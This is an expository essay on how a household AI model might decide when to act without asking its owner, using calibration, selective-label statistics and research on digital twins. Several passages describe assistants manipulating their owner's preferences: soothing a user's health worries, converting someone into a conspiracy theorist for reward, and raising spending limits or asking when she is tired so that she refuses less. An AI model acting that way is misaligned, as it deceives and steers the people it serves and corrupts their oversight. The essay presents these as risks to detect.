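An assistant that weighs probabilities must also be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Suppose it acts without asking in 400 cases, each time putting the chance that the owner would be content at 99 per cent. About four of those actions should be unwanted. If 20 are, the owner was content in only 95 per cent of cases. If a mistake is as bad as 50 interruptions, the assistant should act alone only when that chance is above 98 per cent, so it should have asked in all 400 cases.

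Calibration isn't enough by itself. A model that gives every request a 97 per cent chance of approval is perfectly calibrated for this owner, but the assistant can't use it to predict which 30 requests she will refuse.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the assistant has acted alone 300 times and the owner has never objected. If the true rate of unwanted actions is *r*, the chance of this record is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when *r* ≈ 0.01, so at 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent. For *n* actions without an objection, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

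One unwanted order in a hundred is tolerable for groceries, but the same error rate is far too high for transfers out of a savings account. Showing even that rate for transfers would require the 300 cases to be savings transfers, since successful grocery orders are hardly evidence about savings. The cases would also have to be fairly independent. Three hundred orders from the same two shops test much less than 300 orders from a hundred shops.

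The calculation assumes that she objects to every unwanted action, but she may miss some. If she notices only half, the bound doubles to 2 per cent. If she notices no larger a share than Anthropic's paid testers did, the rate of unwanted actions could be about 7 per cent even after 300 cases without an objection.

### How predictable a person is

No model can be expected to match every answer, because people don't always repeat their own. If a model agrees with an owner on 0.72 of cases, and she repeats her own earlier answers on 0.85 of them, the model has reached 0.72/0.85, or about 0.85, of the attainable level. (The two figures of 0.85 are a coincidence.)

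This measure comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played economic games for real money. A language model then read each transcript and answered as if it were that person. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the survey and the games.

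The 2024 version of the study became known for its figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is a share of people's consistency with themselves, not a raw rate of agreement. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures, which the last column of the table divides by 79.5.

| Basis for predicting survey answers | Accuracy (%) | Share of retest agreement (%) |
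|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 | 44 |
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3 | 75 |
| Demographic details | 60.4 | 76 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Scoring a model by its share of retest agreement can make a poor model look good. Giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75 per cent of retest agreement without using any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and retest agreement a model closes. A model using the interview closes half of the gap (10.1 of 20.2 points), and one using both the interview and the survey closes two-thirds (13.5 points).

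Retest agreement isn't a strict limit on how often a model can agree with the owner either, because an equation can be more consistent than the person it imitates, as Goldberg's clinicians showed. Suppose an owner has a settled yes-or-no answer to every case but gives the wrong one 8.2 per cent of the time. She would give the same answer twice in 85 per cent of cases (0.918² + 0.082²), while a model that had learned all her settled answers would agree with her in 91.8 per cent.

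The games, which people played with real money, bear most directly on spending. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they were retested. The two-hour interviews helped the model predict people's opinions but not their choices in the games.

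### Simulations of individual people since 2024

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. Its simulations of these people, or "digital twins", predicted held-out answers with 71.72 per cent accuracy. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers 81.72 per cent of the time. The ratio between the two averaged 87.67 per cent, similar to Park and colleagues' result.

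Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article. They defined accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. Twins given all of a person's earlier answers scored 0.748, twins given only demographic details scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

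This kind of accuracy doesn't measure whether a twin distinguishes one person from another. Peng and colleagues tested that by checking whether people who gave higher answers than others to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was only 0.20.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four datasets, including these two. In all four, the other participants' average answer was a more accurate prediction than the twins' answers, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tests predictions of personality questionnaires, also concludes that a low average error is no evidence that a model has captured an individual.

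Ahn and colleagues also asked whether the twins failed because people are erratic. They looked at how far each person's answers departed from the average, and used repeated answers to divide the variation in these departures into three parts:

- 38.8 per cent was noise, which changed when people answered again
- 6.4 per cent came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people
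- 54.8 per cent was stable but specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less.

The twins recovered only about a tenth of the stable, question-specific part. Much of it was predictable, since people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of it. Training the models further on human answers made them worse at recovering it in both cases that Ahn and colleagues could test.

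These findings seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose best simulations clearly beat always guessing the most common answer. The newer model may explain some of the difference, but the subject matter probably explains more, because the interviews and the survey covered similar topics. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answered about 10% of the survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another 40%. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues reanalysed, the twins also did far better on questions about policy support than on others.

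A household assistant should therefore learn more about card payments from a few of its owner's judgements about them than from a long conversation about her life. Its designer should also compare its predictions with the average user's answers before claiming that it has learned anything about her. If the average answer matches hers in 65% of cases, the model's 72% agreement is only about a third of the way from there to her own consistency of 85%.

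### Imagined and real choices

A model can pass all these tests on imaginary cases and still fail when the owner's money is involved. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* reviews the evidence on attitudes to risk and concludes that hypothetical choices are a poor guide to real ones. Its main example is an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, published in 2002, in which people chose between safer and riskier lotteries. In one pair, the safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10.

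Holt and Laury found that when payoffs were imaginary, people took about as much risk with large sums as with small ones. When the payoffs were real, people were more cautious overall, and more cautious with large sums than with small ones. If people decide how much freedom to give an agent in the same way, an owner answering questions on a set-up screen will tend to allow too much, especially for the largest amounts.

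FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found a larger gap between what people said and what they did when the choice was moral. They gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it, up to £1 at a time, to reduce a series of electric shocks to someone else. Participants believed the shocks were real, though the videos they watched were recordings. The money they kept could be multiplied by up to ten, and they kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who read a description of the task, said they would keep £1.53 on average.

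People were also wrong about the direction of the difference. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 per cent expected participants to keep less money when the choice was real. One weakness of the comparison is that the first group made 20 separate decisions while the second answered one written question. But when the researchers added context to the imagined version in a second study, the answers moved step by step towards what people really did.

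Other evidence is less discouraging. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports mixed findings on whether imagined choices predict real conduct. It points out that many studies measured each with a single question or action, and that single measurements contain a lot of error. A weak correlation between imagined and real choices may partly reflect that error.

None of these experiments measured how far people would let an agent act, but they suggest that an assistant should use imagined cases for a first guess and include as much of the real situation in them as it can. "May I spend £180 at this shop from your current account, which has £410 in it until Friday?" is a better question than "May I spend £180?" When a similar purchase comes up later, the assistant should still ask, then compare the owner's answer with the one they gave to the imagined case. A few such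 comparisons would show whether this owner is stricter in practice than in imagination.

### What goes missing when the agent stops asking

While the assistant asks about every purchase, it sees both approvals and refusals. Once it starts buying groceries without asking, it sees no more refusals of those purchases, whether or not the user would have refused any. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the classic examples, a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends only after releasing him, and a bank learns whether someone repays only after lending to her. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as having to rely on evidence from the same system that one is trying to improve.

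Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining a model only on cases whose outcomes are observed can move it as far from the right answer as its settings permit. In an example much like theirs, every loan applicant would repay. One in ten has a salary and the rest are self-employed, but the bank lends only to people with a salary. It sees only salaried borrowers repay, so each retraining puts as much weight as possible on having a salary, even if nobody's behaviour changes. A model trained on everyone's results would put no weight on it.

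In the household case, by contrast, the assistant learns the owner's verdict when it asks, but not when it acts alone. Counting her silence as approval makes the problem worse. Suppose that last year the assistant asked her about 200 matters, of which she refused 10, and handled another 800 alone. If it counts the 800 as approvals, it will conclude that only 1 per cent of its proposals were unwanted (10/1,000). Given this record, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 per cent to 81 per cent (810/1,000).

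Adjusting for the missing cases is difficult because some kinds of decision never appear in the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes that the usual statistical corrections require every case to have some chance of appearing. If the assistant never asks about orders under £50, it can only extrapolate from the person's views on larger ones.

### Getting the missing verdicts back

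The assistant can collect some evidence before its owner lets it act without asking. For each purchase, it predicts whether she would want to be asked, records the prediction without showing her, and then asks her anyway. A wrong prediction therefore does no harm, and the assistant gets her verdict every time. But she still has to answer every question during the trial, and at 30 purchases a month it would take ten months to reach 300 cases. Her approvals also don't show whether the assistant could have gone ahead alone, so it has to ask her that from time to time.

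Once the assistant acts alone, it can still ask about a few cases chosen at random. If it takes 40 actions a week and asks about one in 20, she gets two extra questions a week, or about 100 a year. Each refusal then represents about 20 unwanted actions among those the assistant would otherwise have taken. If a year passes without a refusal, the rate of unwanted actions is probably below 3 per cent, provided she reads the questions. In the example above, applying that limit to the 800 unasked actions would reduce the upper bound from 81 per cent to 3.4 per cent. The method takes some of her attention and delays some actions. The assistant also can't do the reverse and act at random where it would usually ask, because that could mean moving her savings to find out whether she minds.

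The assistant could also review past actions with its owner. At the end of the month, it could show her ten actions picked at random and ask of each, "Should I have asked you first?" This doesn't interrupt her, and Salerno and colleagues found that users care about being able to work out afterwards what an agent did. They recommend making important actions easy to review. The sample should include some cases where the assistant did ask, because otherwise the review won't show whether it asks too often.

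The main problem with a review is hindsight. The assistant can reduce its effect by describing what was known at the time and leaving out the outcome, although the person will often remember it. The assistant should also separate complaints about the result from complaints about not being asked. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students new to delegating work to an agent, raises the same question about dissatisfied users, which is whether the agent made an error or exceeded its authority.

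For actions that are too harmful to try out, the assistant can use matched cases that differ in one feature, as DelegationBench did with language models. It might show her the same £2,000 transfer twice, once to an account in her own name and once to an account in her brother's. If she would let the assistant make the first transfer but not the second, the model's answer should change too. A model that gets one case right for the wrong reason will get the other wrong. But the cases are imaginary, and each pair tests only one feature that the designer has thought of.

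Data from other people can also fill some gaps. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers used differences in judges' leniency to learn the outcomes of releasing defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. Similarly, if an owner's assistant doesn't ask her about small orders, the missing verdicts could come from owners whose assistants still ask. This works only as far as their limits resemble hers.

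Where verdicts are still missing, the model can be fitted to pessimistic but plausible assumptions about them. Valdrighi and colleagues give each unseen case a range of possible probabilities and fit the model to the less favourable end. In a simulated lending market, this worked almost as well as fitting the model to all the results. But someone has to supply a range that is both correct and fairly narrow. A range from 0 to 1 adds no information about the unseen cases.

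### When the predictions stop fitting

Suppose a model correctly predicts 90 per cent of an owner's decisions in spring but only 75 per cent in autumn. The model may always have been wrong about a kind of case that rarely came up before. Or the owner may have changed her mind, perhaps because she lost her job or because the assistant influenced her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the last two with a woman called Alice. For the sake of her health, she tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow, even if it didn't influence her change of mind. In a second version, the assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing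 her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet, which would have horrified her earlier self.

Carroll and colleagues give a mathematical example in which an ordinary objective rewards an assistant for changing a person's preferences. The assistant can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at +100. If the assistant adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, it should convert him whenever it expects more than two exposures in total. Scoring every exposure by Bob's original preferences avoids this, but it would also hold him to bad preferences he would otherwise have outgrown. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the assistant too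 cautious to be of much use.

An assistant judged by how rarely its owner refuses could drift in a similar way, for instance by asking when she is tired or by gradually raising the amounts. Its predictions might then become more accurate, so accuracy doesn't prove that the assistant hasn't influenced her preferences.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. Imagine that an owner gets used to what her assistant does, and the most she is content for it to spend without asking is £40 plus 60 per cent of its current limit. If the limit starts at £50, she comes to accept £70. The assistant learns this and raises its limit to £70, and she comes to accept £82. The two figures converge on £100, where the assistant's model of her is exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, and prove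 that under certain conditions repeated retraining converges to one if people respond weakly enough to the model. If each extra pound on the limit raised the amount she accepts by more than a pound, the limit would rise indefinitely. Stability doesn't show that she would have chosen £100 without the assistant's influence, and in this example she started far below it.

Different evidence bears on each of the three explanations.

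| Explanation | Her answers to old cases, asked again | Other owners with a different assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | Mostly the same | No reason to expect a change |
| She changed her mind for other reasons | Different | Similar changes if they had similar experiences |
| The assistant changed her mind | Different, and often closer to what it already does | Smaller changes, or changes in another direction |

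To use the middle column, the assistant needs to know how often she changes her answers even when her limits haven't moved. If she normally repeats 85 per cent of her answers, she should change about three in a set of 20 old cases. Eight or more changes would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so they would be good evidence that her limits have moved.

Filling in the last column requires data from many people. Researchers could get it by randomly assigning starting limits, the same experiment that could separate discovered from constructed preferences, or by introducing a feature to some owners months before others. Wheeler and colleagues also call for studies that follow how people's boundaries change as they experience successful and failed delegation. With a single owner, the best clues are the timing and direction of changes. A limit that falls the week after a fraud probably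 reflects the fraud. One that rises gradually for a year, always just behind what the assistant is already doing, is more suspicious, although the owner may have come to trust the assistant. Some of these limits won't have existed before the assistant first asked, so those have no original preference to return to.

### When to narrow latitude

The assistant needn't know the cause before it becomes more careful. If it asks too much for a few weeks, the owner loses some time, whereas an unnoticed change in her limits could cost her a good deal more. It should start asking again about the kind of action concerned whenever:

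- she says so, or objects to even one action with grave consequences
- refusals in the random sample become more frequent than the accepted rate allows
- something important changes in her life, such as her income or who lives with her
- the developer replaces the model that runs the assistant, since the earlier record belongs to a different agent.

The second condition needs a numerical threshold. If she accepts that 2 per cent of small purchases will be unwanted, two refusals among ten random questions would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so two refusals would be reason enough for the assistant to stop buying without asking. It should make this change only for that kind of purchase. If one bad shoe order made it ask about everything from milk to train tickets, she would soon go back to approving requests without reading them.

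Restoring or extending the assistant's freedom to act without asking should require more than a run of good predictions. If the assistant suspects that it has influenced her, it could show her the limit she set in January beside the one it uses now, list what it has done under each, and ask which she wants, with neither preselected. It shouldn't automatically return to the January limit, because she, like Alice, may have had good reasons to change her mind.
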